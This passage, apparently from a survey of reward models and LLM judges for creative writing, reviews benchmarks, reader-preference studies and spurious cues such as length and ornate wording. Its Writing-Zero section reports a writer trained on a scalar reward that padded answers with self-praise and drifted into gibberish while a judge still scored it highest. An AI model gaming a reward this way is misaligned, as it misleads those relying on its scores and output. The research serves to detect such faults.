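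Xu and colleagues obtained 63.2% with two models, one that writes criteria for each prompt and one that applies them. They trained the models in turns, rewarding each when the final choice matched a human or synthetic preference label, and used general data with no special focus on creative writing. This is the best result in their comparison, but only 3.4 points above the 59.8%. In independent tests on these preference pairs in 2026, reward models thus score well below 81.8%.

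Even if reasoning makes a judge more accurate, it may not help when the judge is put to use. Raychev and colleagues found that story judges trained to reason were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that answered without reasoning, but did worse when they used the judges' verdicts downstream. Their reference judge also answered without reasoning and came from the same model family as the non-reasoning judges, so that similarity may explain some of the reversal.

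### StoryRMB

Every text in WritingPreferenceBench comes from a language model, so the benchmark cannot be used to test whether reward models undervalue human writing. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, which can be used to test this. Each of its 1,133 items has a prompt, one chosen story and three rejected ones, and a reward model is right if it scores the chosen story highest. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

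In 624 items, language models wrote all four stories. Four other language models rated the stories, and Xia and colleagues compared the resulting rankings. The rankings largely agreed in 394 items, and for these, annotators checked the combined ranking and left it unchanged if they could not decide. Annotators ranked the stories themselves in the remaining 230.

The other 509 items each have a human-written winner from the WritingPrompts forum and three rejected stories by language models. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators only to confirm it, then dropped 91 items in which the annotators were unsure. Annotators tend to agree with an answer they are asked to confirm, so these labels are weaker evidence than a blind ranking.

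GPT-4o did best among existing models, with 66.3%. Preferring even one rival to the chosen story makes an answer wrong, so this score can't be compared directly with 66% on pairs. Against one rival at a time, GPT-4o preferred the chosen story somewhere between 66% and 89% of the time. The best existing score-only model, ArmoRM, reached 49.7%. The model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on expert edits scored 24.0%, about the same as guessing, and QRM, a general reward model, scored 14.9%.

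A score that far below 25% means that the model gives higher scores to something the rejected stories have. Xia and colleagues found that existing models did much worse when the winner was human-written, and suspect a preference for machine-written text. A preference for long stories could also explain some of these failures, because they did not match the stories for length and do not give separate lengths for winners and losers. They prompted the language models to write at least a set number of words. The average story in the benchmark has 3,011 words, while a human story needed only 100 to qualify.

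### Training StoryReward

To do better, Xia and colleagues assembled 93,729 training pairs in four ways:

1. About 6,000 pairs match two human stories from Douban, a Chinese website, with the more widely read one as the winner. GPT-4o wrote a prompt that could have led to both.
2. About 30,000 pairs set a human story against a language model's rewrite of it, which changes, for example, the ending or the emotional tone.
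3. About 10,000 pairs contain two machine-written stories. The model behind the winner saw a human version of the story, and the model behind the loser did not.
4. The rest, about half, are pairs of machine-written stories. Either a larger model picked the winner, or the story by the larger model won automatically.

Only the first group records what readers chose. The second and third rest on assumptions about which text is better, and Xia and colleagues checked each assumption on just 20 examples.

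The third method replaced one that failed. They had first used the human stories themselves as winners against machine-written losers, but the resulting reward model scored below 30% on StoryRMB. They suggest that it had learned superficial differences between human and machine language. That cannot be the full explanation, because a model that only recognised human writing would score 59%, by getting the 509 items with human winners right and a quarter of the others by chance. The failed model must have learned something narrower, perhaps quirks of its training stories that did not carry over to new ones.

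Training on the final mixture raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small general model, from 53.5% to 75.0%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 24.3% to 61.4%. Xia and colleagues also retrained the Qwen version with one group of pairs replaced by an equal number from larger and smaller models. Accuracy fell to 69.9% when they replaced the rewrites. They report 73.9% when they replaced the Douban pairs, but the scores for the five kinds of item in the same table row average 75.0%, which matches the full model. The Douban pairs, which are based on real readership, therefore added little or nothing overall.

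StoryReward, the model Xia and colleagues trained, did better on items with human-written winners than on the others, so some of its improvement may come from recognising human style. They looked for one such cue in the kurtosis of sentence length, which is high when a text has more very short or very long sentences than usual. Kurtosis was 11.8% higher in the stories the Qwen version chose than in the correct ones, and 12.8% higher in its wrong choices. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat uneven sentence lengths as a sign of quality. ArmoRM was skewed further in the other direction, with kurtosis 23.6% lower in its choices than in the correct stories.

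The best evidence that StoryReward has better judgement comes from a test in which human style could not help, because Llama-3.1-70B wrote all the candidates. It wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and annotators ranked them. They ranked the pick of StoryReward's Qwen version above ArmoRM's for 69% of prompts and below it for 22%, and the two models picked the same story for the other 9%. Against four other reward models, the Qwen version won on 68% to 75% of prompts and lost on 14% to 26%. StoryReward must therefore have learned something that readers value beyond signs of human authorship, although a preference for a particular length could still have contributed to these results.

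## Inflated prose from models trained against writing rewards

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, measured some of the ways that training on a flawed reward changes a model's writing. They trained the same starting model, Qwen3-32B-Base, with two kinds of reward. The data were mainly Chinese, and the tasks ranged from essays to text messages.

### Two ways to reward a writer

The first set-up used a scalar, or score-only, reward model. It had learned from about 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing. For each prompt the writer produces a group of answers, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns their scores into training signals:

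signal = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive signal more probable. For example, if four answers scored 1, 2, 3 and 10, their signals would be −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and +1.70. In a group of 16, a single outlier can have a signal of up to 3.9.

The second set-up used a pairwise generative reward model. Given two answers, it writes criteria suited to the prompt, criticises both answers and scores each from 0 to 10. The training algorithm picks one answer from the group at random as a reference. Answers that beat the reference get +1 and the others get −1. A narrow win gets the same reward as a wide one, so exaggerating a feature to win by more brings no extra reward.

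A cue can still do harm when the reward is capped this way. The reference comes from the same model as the answers, so if longer answers win, the references grow longer, and the next round's answers must be longer still to beat them. Jia and colleagues also drop a prompt when 13 or more of 16 comparisons have the same result, partly because the reference may contain a superficial pattern that the reward model is too sensitive to.

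### Answers that explain their own merits

The two rewards led to different lengths, for which the paper states no unit:

| Writer | Mean response length | Mean length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the scalar reward | 1,872 | 417 |
| Trained with the pairwise reward (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on examples, no reward training | 1,251 | 125 |

A self-explanation is a passage after the requested text that justifies or praises it. When response length includes these passages, they account for about 62% of the length gap between the two reward-trained writers. Without them, the writer trained with the scalar reward still produces text 18% longer than the other writer's.

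One test prompt was a request for the words of a farewell card for a cat that had lived with its owner for 15 years. A model trained with the scalar reward wrote four cards in different styles, followed by an analysis of their design. The model trained with the pairwise reward wrote one poem but also added a list of five design ideas. Both started from the fine-tuned model in the table's last row, so the pairwise reward did not stop that model from adding unrequested material.

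Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind studied more than 50,000 machine-written stories and found that the stories over-explain their themes, according to 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because it's stupid and bad*. Their comparison with human stories does not show whether reward training causes the over-explaining.

The scalar reward caused a worse problem than padding, because some of the writer's answers turned into gibberish early in training. WritingBench, a public benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, still gave this writer the highest score in the comparison, 8.87 out of 10, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55 and Writing-Zero at 8.29. Jia and colleagues also used an evaluation model trained on human judgements of answers to their own 211 test prompts. It gave the scalar-reward writer 2.83 and Writing-Zero 3.84. This evaluation model is itself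 a scalar reward model, so such models can detect gibberish if they are trained on suitable examples.

The scalar reward model matched people's preferences on 64.7% of fixed test pairs of cultural and creative writing, against 57.5% for the pairwise model, yet training with it produced the worse writer. This fits the finding of Raychev and colleagues that a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs can be a poor predictor of its usefulness in training.

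Pairwise comparison may not account for all of the improvement, because the training algorithm and the preference data also changed. The pairwise model learned from about 10,000 writing pairs in which the scalar model had given the winner a high score, well above the loser's. If the scalar model favoured longer text, this filter would have kept too many pairs in which the longer text won and passed that preference on to the pairwise model. Writing-Zero's shorter answers are more impressive given this risk.

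Human evaluators found a smaller difference between writers that started from the fine-tuned model. On 166 prompts, they preferred the pairwise-trained writer 28 times and the scalar-trained one 18 times, and rated the two equal on the other 120. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The pairwise-trained writer clearly improved on the fine-tuned model itself, with 47 wins and 13 losses.

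### A reward based on screenwriters' choices

In January 2026 another Alibaba team adapted the random-reference method to fiction in *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026). Professional screenwriters chose between the two story continuations in each of more than 4,000 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then analysed each pair in both orders. The team kept about 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice, and trained a reward model to imitate the analyses. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others that several language models had labelled unanimously. These machine labels add data without further human labelling, but they can also pass on any cue that the labelling models share.

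The largest version agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size agreed on only 54.1%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 500 pairs. The Bradley–Terry form probably doesn't fully explain the low score, since it did well on LitBench.

Li and colleagues also tried to make training more stable. Reinforcement learning on text can swing between good and bad outputs or collapse into a narrow pattern. Their remedy weights each output by whether it was right and how uncertain the model was when producing it. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words, and they divide outputs at the batch median:

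| Model's state | Weight if right | Weight if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Uncertain | 1.5 | 1.0 |

So training strongly corrects confident mistakes but does little to reinforce successes that the model already produces with confidence. "Right" means agreeing with the label for the reward model, and writing a story that the reward model rates above the reference story for the story writer.

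With equal weights, the reward varied more and training was occasionally unstable. Evaluators preferred the stories from weighted training in 58.9% of comparisons. The weights make training smoother but do not correct the reward model. If the reward model gives extra points for ornate wording, smoother training will produce ornate wording more consistently. The reward also rose throughout the run by Baldo and colleagues in which almost every story came to include the word "galactic".

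This work includes a control that *Writing-Zero* lacks, in which only the reward model changes and the optimiser and weights stay the same. In 62.7% of comparisons, evaluators preferred stories from the model trained with the generative reward to stories from the one trained with the Bradley–Terry reward. The Bradley–Terry reward model was barely better than guessing, so the result mainly shows that an informative reward beats a nearly uninformative one.

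In a separate comparison on 300 prompts, the finished system's stories won 59.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 25.4%. Li and colleagues do not report how long or ornate the stories were. They conclude that good storytelling does not need verbosity, citing a graph in which outputs shrink from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,500, but those outputs appear to be the reward model's analyses, not stories.

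### High marks for pseudo-literary nonsense

Ornate wording is harder to detect than length, because a strange phrase may be a good metaphor. In August 2025, Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, criticised the fiction of OpenAI's GPT-5 for metaphors that make little sense when examined. In one, a narrator adjusts the filter on a microphone as if politely counting the German language's teeth. The image is vivid, but it is hard to say what the two actions have in common.

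Heilig tested the same kind of wording on models acting as judges, and repeated the work with newer models in 2026. Malay Mail's *‘Ripe for exploitation’* (2026), an AFP news report, describes the later tests. Heilig started with three short, plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then made increasingly far-fetched versions with words from several categories, including parts of the body, film noir and technical jargon. The models rated the literary quality of each version out of 10 many times.

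One of the most extreme versions, which the models rated highly, began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Heilig found that the models consistently scored nonsense above more sensible wording, even with their reasoning features on. The tests covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest in March 2026. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed the models' verdicts, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

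The method resembles the single-change test, most closely in the mild versions. The extreme versions drop the man, the street and the camera as well as the plain words, so the content changes too. The starting text is also deliberately flat, and many readers would rate its literary quality low. Having people rate the same versions would show how much of the models' preference people share.

In the August account, Heilig also concluded that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models would rate highly. This would explain why the model's fiction resembles the nonsense it overrates. AI companies do use models to judge other models' work, and Heilig warns that such faults can pass from one version to the next. But nobody can tell from the scores what rewards OpenAI used. A model could also have learned from ordinary books and reviews to associate odd diction with literary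 praise, and then written and judged accordingly. Human raters impressed by unusual words could have had the same effect.

A user on OpenAI's forum suggested a simpler cause in *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*. A higher temperature makes a model choose less probable words more often, and the user thought this made GPT-5's prose sound off. Setting the temperature to zero in GPT-5-chat, a related model, seemed to remove most of the problems, but that comparison changed the model as well as the temperature. Temperature also cannot explain the high ratings, since Heilig supplied the nonsense and the models only scored it.

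The gibberish in *Writing-Zero* is better evidence that such a process is possible. A writing model began producing unreadable text while training on one reward model, and a separate judge, WritingBench, gave the result top marks. The reward model had been trained on preference data, so this kind of failure can happen without training directly against a general LLM judge. To test Heilig's explanation, researchers could train two copies of a writing model that differ only in whether an LLM judge supplies the reward, then have people read the output of both.

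Later GPT models sometimes called Heilig's phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig took this to mean that someone at OpenAI had noticed the earlier test and modified the chatbot, but the published phrases may instead have ended up in the training data. Either way, a judge that recognises known test phrases may still misjudge new ones, so repeated tests need new phrases.

One possible remedy is to tell the judge to penalise ornament. *Frankentext* (2025), a work on stories stitched from random fragments of text, prompts Claude to penalise "polished, ornamental, or overly literary prose" and to prefer striking expression, even if it is rough, fragmented or unusual. Heilig's sentence is ornamental but also fragmented and unusual, so this prompt could raise or lower its score. Telling the judge to check what each metaphor means would address the fault more directly.

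Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Malay Mail, doubts that people are so different, since almost all forms of reasoning have blind spots. A dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize supports this view. *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* criticises a regional winner for nonsensical metaphors and suggests that a language model wrote it. The magazine Granta asked Claude, which said that AI was almost certainly involved, but this is weak evidence. The essay acknowledges that people also write incoherent metaphors, and questions how the story could win. If its criticism is fair, human judges rewarded the same kind of prose, and a reward model trained on their choices could learn to reward it too.

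### How to measure rare wording

Researchers can measure how rare a text's words are without asking anyone whether it is good. One measure is the mean log frequency:

mean log frequency = (log f₁ + log f₂ + … + log fₙ) / n

where f is how often each word occurs in a large reference collection. A common choice is the base-10 logarithm of occurrences per billion words. A word that appears once in every thousand words then scores 6, and one that appears once in a million scores 3. Lower averages mean rarer words. A second measure is the share of words outside a fixed list, such as the 5,000 most common words of English.

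Here is an invented sentence in two versions:

- **Plain:** The old man sat by the window and watched the rain.
- **Inflated:** The senescent patriarch languished by the casement and surveilled the deluge.

Both have 11 words, so length cannot separate them. The frequencies behind these scores are rough values for illustration:

| Version | Mean log frequency of the six content words | Words outside the common list |
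|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.3 | 0 of 11 |
| Inflated | 2.3 | 6 of 11 |

A difference of three points means that the inflated version's content words are typically a thousand times rarer. One reason to leave out words such as "the", "by" and "and" is that they are very common and the same in both versions, so including them would roughly halve the difference.

Both measures ignore word order, so shuffling a sentence doesn't change its score. They also miss nonsense made from everyday words, such as "the rain sat on the window's old man". Counting word sequences that never occur in the reference collection would catch that phrase, but it would also flag every fresh metaphor. A new phrase must also make sense and suit its context, and people still have to judge that. A story set in a hospital contains rare words for good reason, so comparisons are safest between two versions of the same scene.

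### "Delve" and other overused words

A model can overuse a word that is not especially rare. Researchers detect this by dividing the word's rate in machine-written text by its rate in comparable human text. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", whose growing use in scientific abstracts probably came from language models. They found no evidence that model architecture, choice of algorithm or training data caused the overuse. Comparisons between models were consistent with a role for human feedback, but an exploratory study with readers was inconclusive, because people may have reacted differently to "delve" than to the other words.

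Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), tested the role of feedback more directly. Juzek and Ward first compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after training on feedback to find words that the training may have made more common. They then imitated the feedback procedure by asking people to choose between variants of a text with and without such words. The participants systematically preferred the variants with these words.

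The experiment shows that human choices can supply the cue, but its participants were not Meta's raters, who may have chosen differently. The comparison between model versions also does not isolate the raters' influence, because developers usually also fine-tune a model on example answers before release.

Even a slight preference among raters can make such a word much more common. Suppose they prefer the variant with "delve" 55% of the time, all else being equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the odds of using the word by e^(0.20/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, enough to raise the word's use from 1 text in 100 to about 7 in 100.

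Each rater may also have judged the text correctly. "Delve" can improve a paragraph, and a rater who sees it once has no reason to object. Readers get annoyed when they see it in text after text, which a rater comparing two texts cannot observe. Juzek and Ward add that the people who give feedback and the people who use the model may expect different wording.

### When rich vocabulary is a merit

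Rare words can be the right ones. A casement is a window that opens on hinges, so the word is more informative than "window" if a character is about to climb out through it. "Deluge" is better than "rain" when the street is about to flood. A pompous professor narrating a story might well say "senescent", and a plainer word would lose the joke. A reward model that penalised every uncommon word would mark down precise description along with padding, and push writers towards blandness.

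The expert editors who worked on Chakrabarty and colleagues' corpus treated both purple prose and a lack of specific detail as faults. Fixing purple prose often means choosing a plainer word, but adding specific detail may require a rarer one, so average word frequency can't be used to judge whether an edit improved the writing. The right level also varies by reader, and many readers like accessible poems.

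Applying the single-change test to one word at a time is more informative. If readers prefer a passage with "casement" to the same passage with "window", the rarer word deserves its higher score. Controlled rewrites of this kind have shown that reward models favour added jargon more than people do.

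## What readers reward in poems and stories

Reward models learn some of their cues from raters' preferences. Readers without literary training tend to favour writing they can follow at once, and in several experiments they preferred machine-written poems and prose to work by accomplished human writers. A reward model trained on their choices would learn the same preference.

### ChatGPT against ten famous poets

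The best-known of these experiments, from 2024, used ChatGPT-3.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery chose five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Whitman, Dickinson and Plath, and avoided their most famous poems. They then asked ChatGPT for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each poet, regardless of quality.

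Nature Asia's *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*, a press release from the journal's publisher, describes two studies. In the first, 1,634 people each read ten poems and guessed which were written by humans. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the five poems they thought least likely to be written by a human were all by human poets.

In the second study, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including overall quality, beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery randomly divided these readers into three groups, telling one that people had written the poems, another that AI had, and the third nothing. The readers told nothing rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. Those told that AI had written the poems gave lower ratings than those told that people had on 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever had really written them.

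The evidence is strongest for the label effect, because those two groups differed only in the label. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* also reports that readers penalize creative writing they know is by AI, and leaves open whether the penalty will last. The penalty should matter little when a rater knows that models wrote both texts in a preference pair, because it lowers both ratings. When a human wrote one of the texts, the rater's guess about the author can affect the choice, and in Porter and Machery's first study most guesses were wrong.

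Porter and Machery suggest that readers preferred the machine poems partly because they were easier to understand. Their evidence is that readers in the first study wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the machine poems. About 90% of these readers read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds did not know their assigned poet at all.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts this explanation but has a low opinion of the machine poems. He also found many other differences between the two sets. One machine poem was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, all but two regularly alternated stressed and unstressed syllables, and all but six rhymed AABB or ABAB or were in rhymed couplets. They also used easier vocabulary and contained no literary allusions. Porter, quoted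 in Smithsonian Magazine, gave a similar example. Dickinson sometimes breaks a rhyme scheme on purpose, but ChatGPT's imitations of her never did.

Readers may have liked the regular rhymes, the familiar words or the clear meaning. The human poems were also probably harder to read, since four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English. Davis suspects that more popular poets, such as Longfellow or Frost, would have done better.

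### A repetition in Czech

Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, ran a similar experiment with a newer model. They cut 16 published Czech poems at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza, and compared it with the poet's own. Half the poems were modern verse and half were nonsense verse. Each of the 126 readers judged 16 stanzas and never saw both versions of the same stanza.

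The readers identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time. On a five-step scale starting at 0, their average liking was 2.0 for the AI stanzas and 1.4 for the human ones. Ratings differed even more by who they believed the author was, averaging 2.3 for stanzas they thought were human and 1.0 for those they thought were by AI. Marklová and colleagues point out that the belief may affect the rating, but readers may also assume that a stanza they dislike is by AI.

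The two kinds of verse allow a rough check on whether ease of understanding is behind the preference:

| Average rating | Modern, AI | Modern, human | Nonsense, AI | Nonsense, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 2.49 | 1.61 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Imaginative | 2.30 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| Rhymes | 1.08 | 0.31 | 1.54 | 1.53 |

Readers found the machine stanzas more imaginative only in modern verse, where they also thought the stanzas made more sense. This advantage disappeared in nonsense verse, where neither author's stanzas made much sense to them. That fits Porter and Machery's explanation, but rhyme follows the same pattern, so we can't tell from these figures whether their explanation or rhyme accounts for the difference.

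Marklová and colleagues also cite a German study from 2022 in which readers rated machine-written verse below human verse. They present it as a sign that results may vary by language. But that study used GPT-2, a much weaker model, which is at least as likely to explain the difference.

Clarity may also contribute to readers' wrong guesses. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, readers who compared pairs of texts tended to assume that the easier one to read was human, but they found the human text easier only about 30% of the time. Feedback partly corrected this assumption.

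Readers want more from a poem than ease of understanding. *Parallelisms and deviations* compares poems with proverbs and humorous couplets. Readers found the poems the hardest to understand but gave them the highest aesthetic ratings. People may expect poetry to be somewhat difficult and still prefer the clearer of two poems.

### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of expert and general readers on the same prose passages. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. The general readers were 516 college graduates from an online platform.

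The experts first wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Each worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers then compared a human passage with a machine passage without knowing which was which, and no expert judged their own work. In one task, readers chose the better-written passage. In the other, they saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style.

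In a second condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They split the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained each author's copy to write the excerpts from their summaries. They kept the original passage that the writers had to imitate out of the training data.

The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Its ratio of 0.13 for experts judging quality is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. The two odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. Those odds are √0.13, or 0.36 to 1, which means that experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. They preferred human writing by nearly three to one, not by the factor of eight described in the paper. The table gives the shares for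 fine-tuned models as reported and converts the others from odds ratios in this way.

| Readers and question | AI chosen, prompted models (%) | AI chosen, fine-tuned models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27 | 58 |
| General readers, quality | 57 | 70 |
| Experts, style | 29 | 74 |
| General readers, style | 51 | 80 |

A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would learn to favor the prompted models' prose, while one trained on the experts' choices would learn the opposite. In the Bradley–Terry model, machine prose leads by 0.30 points among general readers and trails by 1.02 points among experts. General readers also agreed with one another much less about quality, scoring 0.08 to the experts' 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Conflicting individual tastes largely cancel out in training, leaving the general readers' small preference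 for machine prose.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons readers gave for their verdicts. The expert verdicts appear to be the same ones, but the 131 lay judges were a different group. Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. In one pair, an expert praised the distinctive voice of a passage that a lay judge had to read twice. Another lay judge complained of unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences.

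Experts can also judge writing by how easy it is to read. After learning that they had preferred some AI passages, one writer admitted they had looked mainly for readability, and worried about choosing the easier passage over the more unusual one.

### Why fine-tuning changed the experts' minds

Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that experts disliked. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated more likely to be AI-written, while general readers hardly penalised them. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on experts' choices, and all three stylistic features that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured, including clichés, accounted for about 25%.

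That leaves most of the effect unexplained. The experts may have noticed other weaknesses, or they may have recognised machine writing and marked it down for that reason, as Porter and Machery's readers did when they saw the label. In the second case, the experts' preference was partly a response to a spurious cue, the text's apparent source.

The two conditions also differed in their authors and models, since only GPT-4o was fine-tuned, and only on 30 of the 50 authors. Comparing the results author by author partly corrects for this. Fine-tuning raised the share of readers who chose the AI passage for quality for 24 of the 30 authors, by a median of 13 percentage points. The human passages were all imitations too, so the results are weak evidence of how these writers would fare in their own voices.

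### Typicality bias

Ease of reading is hard to measure, but a language model can estimate how predictable a text is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use this to study typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour familiar text. They connect it to psychological findings that people like things they have met before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. Their formula adds a familiarity term to the reward:

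r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r_true is the response's real usefulness, and ε is noise. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model, which has learned only to predict text, assigns to the response. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more predictable answer had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. At 0.57, an answer whose tokens are on average twice as probable as the other answer's would get the higher helpfulness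 rating about 60% of the time.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more predictable one may also be clearer or more complete, and the analysis of these pairs does not control for clarity, completeness or length. Part of the 0.57 weight could therefore reflect better quality. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time, but GPT-4 labeled one of them. The HelpSteer pairs are assistant answers, so the weight for stories and poems could be quite different.

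The formula also implies that training narrows variety. With the familiarity term in the reward and a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal solution for the generator becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

An exponent above 1 widens the gap between probable and rare responses. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent γ is 6.7. If two responses are equally good but one was twice as probable as the other before training, it becomes about 104 times as probable afterward. Many different stories can answer the same prompt equally well, so a slight preference for the familiar can determine which of them a model writes. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety mode collapse.

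The measured weight doesn't support such a large effect for long texts. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a text of n tokens, the exponent is 1 + α/(nβ). With 200 tokens and the same β, the exponent is only 1.03, and the factor of 104 falls to 2.04. The bias still has the direction they describe, but a strong loss of variety in stories would need a much weaker KL penalty, a larger bias or another cause.

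Later work also suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) finds that 88.3% of 20,000 stories by four models contain at least one of 11 words, which include character names, places and professions. These words are uncommon in published English fiction, and their frequency in the available training data does not explain the pattern. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that training after the base stage makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it is used as a judge. It also cites earlier evidence that generated text is worse when it is very probable or very improbable. The familiarity term in the formula, by contrast, always favours the more probable text.

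Zhang and colleagues' own remedy changes the prompt rather than the reward. Asking a model for several responses, with a probability for each, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. The model could evidently still produce varied writing after training, although this result does not establish why it normally doesn't.

### Rating conditions

Raters with little time may rely on what they notice first, such as a clear opening line in a poem or an attractive face in a picture. A single reading puts a difficult poem at a disadvantage, because part of its appeal may emerge on the second. Paying raters per comparison rewards speed, and asking them to pick the "better" text leaves them to decide what "better" means. Each of these conditions could strengthen a preference for familiar writing.

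The experiments described here tested some conditions but not others:

- **Authorship labels:** Porter and Machery assigned them at random and found a clear effect.
- **The question:** Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about both quality and style. With prompted models, general readers chose AI 57% of the time for quality and 51% for style. The style task also showed the original passage, so the wording of the question was not the only difference.
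- **Pay:** Experts received $75 for ten quality comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour. Pay therefore differed along with training, and its effect cannot be isolated.
- **Time and rereading:** Neither Porter and Machery's published explanation nor the comparison of experts with general readers rests on a test that varied these.

Haste probably doesn't fully explain why readers preferred machine writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues required every reader to justify each choice in two or three sentences with evidence from the text, and general readers still preferred the machine passages. The Czech readers, who were students and acquaintances of the researchers rather than crowd workers, also preferred the machine stanzas.

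### Accessibility as a taste

Many readers have a real taste for accessible writing. They say they prefer it because it is easy to read, and the preference appears in both poetry and prose and in two languages, so it does fairly well on the transfer test. Wanting a poem to be clear on first reading is not a mistake. Even Davis, who considers the real Whitman poem in the experiment far better than its cheerful, shallow imitation, accepts that preferring the imitation "may be perfectly reasonable".

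*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimates how much weight each reader gives to various features of a text, and finds that readers fall into groups that closely match their expertise. One group, mostly lay readers, values both accessibility and linguistic richness, including varied vocabulary.

Experts do not provide a neutral standard either. The writers in the MFA study had similar training, which could explain some of their agreement, and they chose machine prose more often than not once it no longer had its usual mannerisms. Their judgements are a better guide for a literary magazine than for a greeting-card company, which would do better to ask general readers. A reward model trained on both groups' judgements without distinguishing them would represent neither group very well.

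Accessibility is a spurious cue when a reader mistakes their own confusion for a flaw in the poem and would change their mind if they understood it. It is also spurious when a reward model penalizes long sentences in an imitation of Wallace, where the task calls for them. And training on a reader's preference for one clear, rhymed poem over one difficult poem pushes a generator toward writing every poem in rhymed four-line stanzas, which the reader never asked for.

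An experiment could separate confusion from taste by helping some readers understand a difficult poem. Half the readers would rate the poem after one reading, and the other half after a second reading with a short note on the hard lines. If the second group liked the poem much more, confusion would partly explain the first group's low ratings. If both groups gave similarly low ratings, the readers probably prefer a different kind of poem.

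## Rewritten passages for detecting and removing spurious cues in prose

The paired texts in LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench differ in many ways, and filtering by length leaves most of those differences. For the single-change test, researchers instead make their own pairs, usually by having a language model rewrite a passage.

### Magnifying one feature

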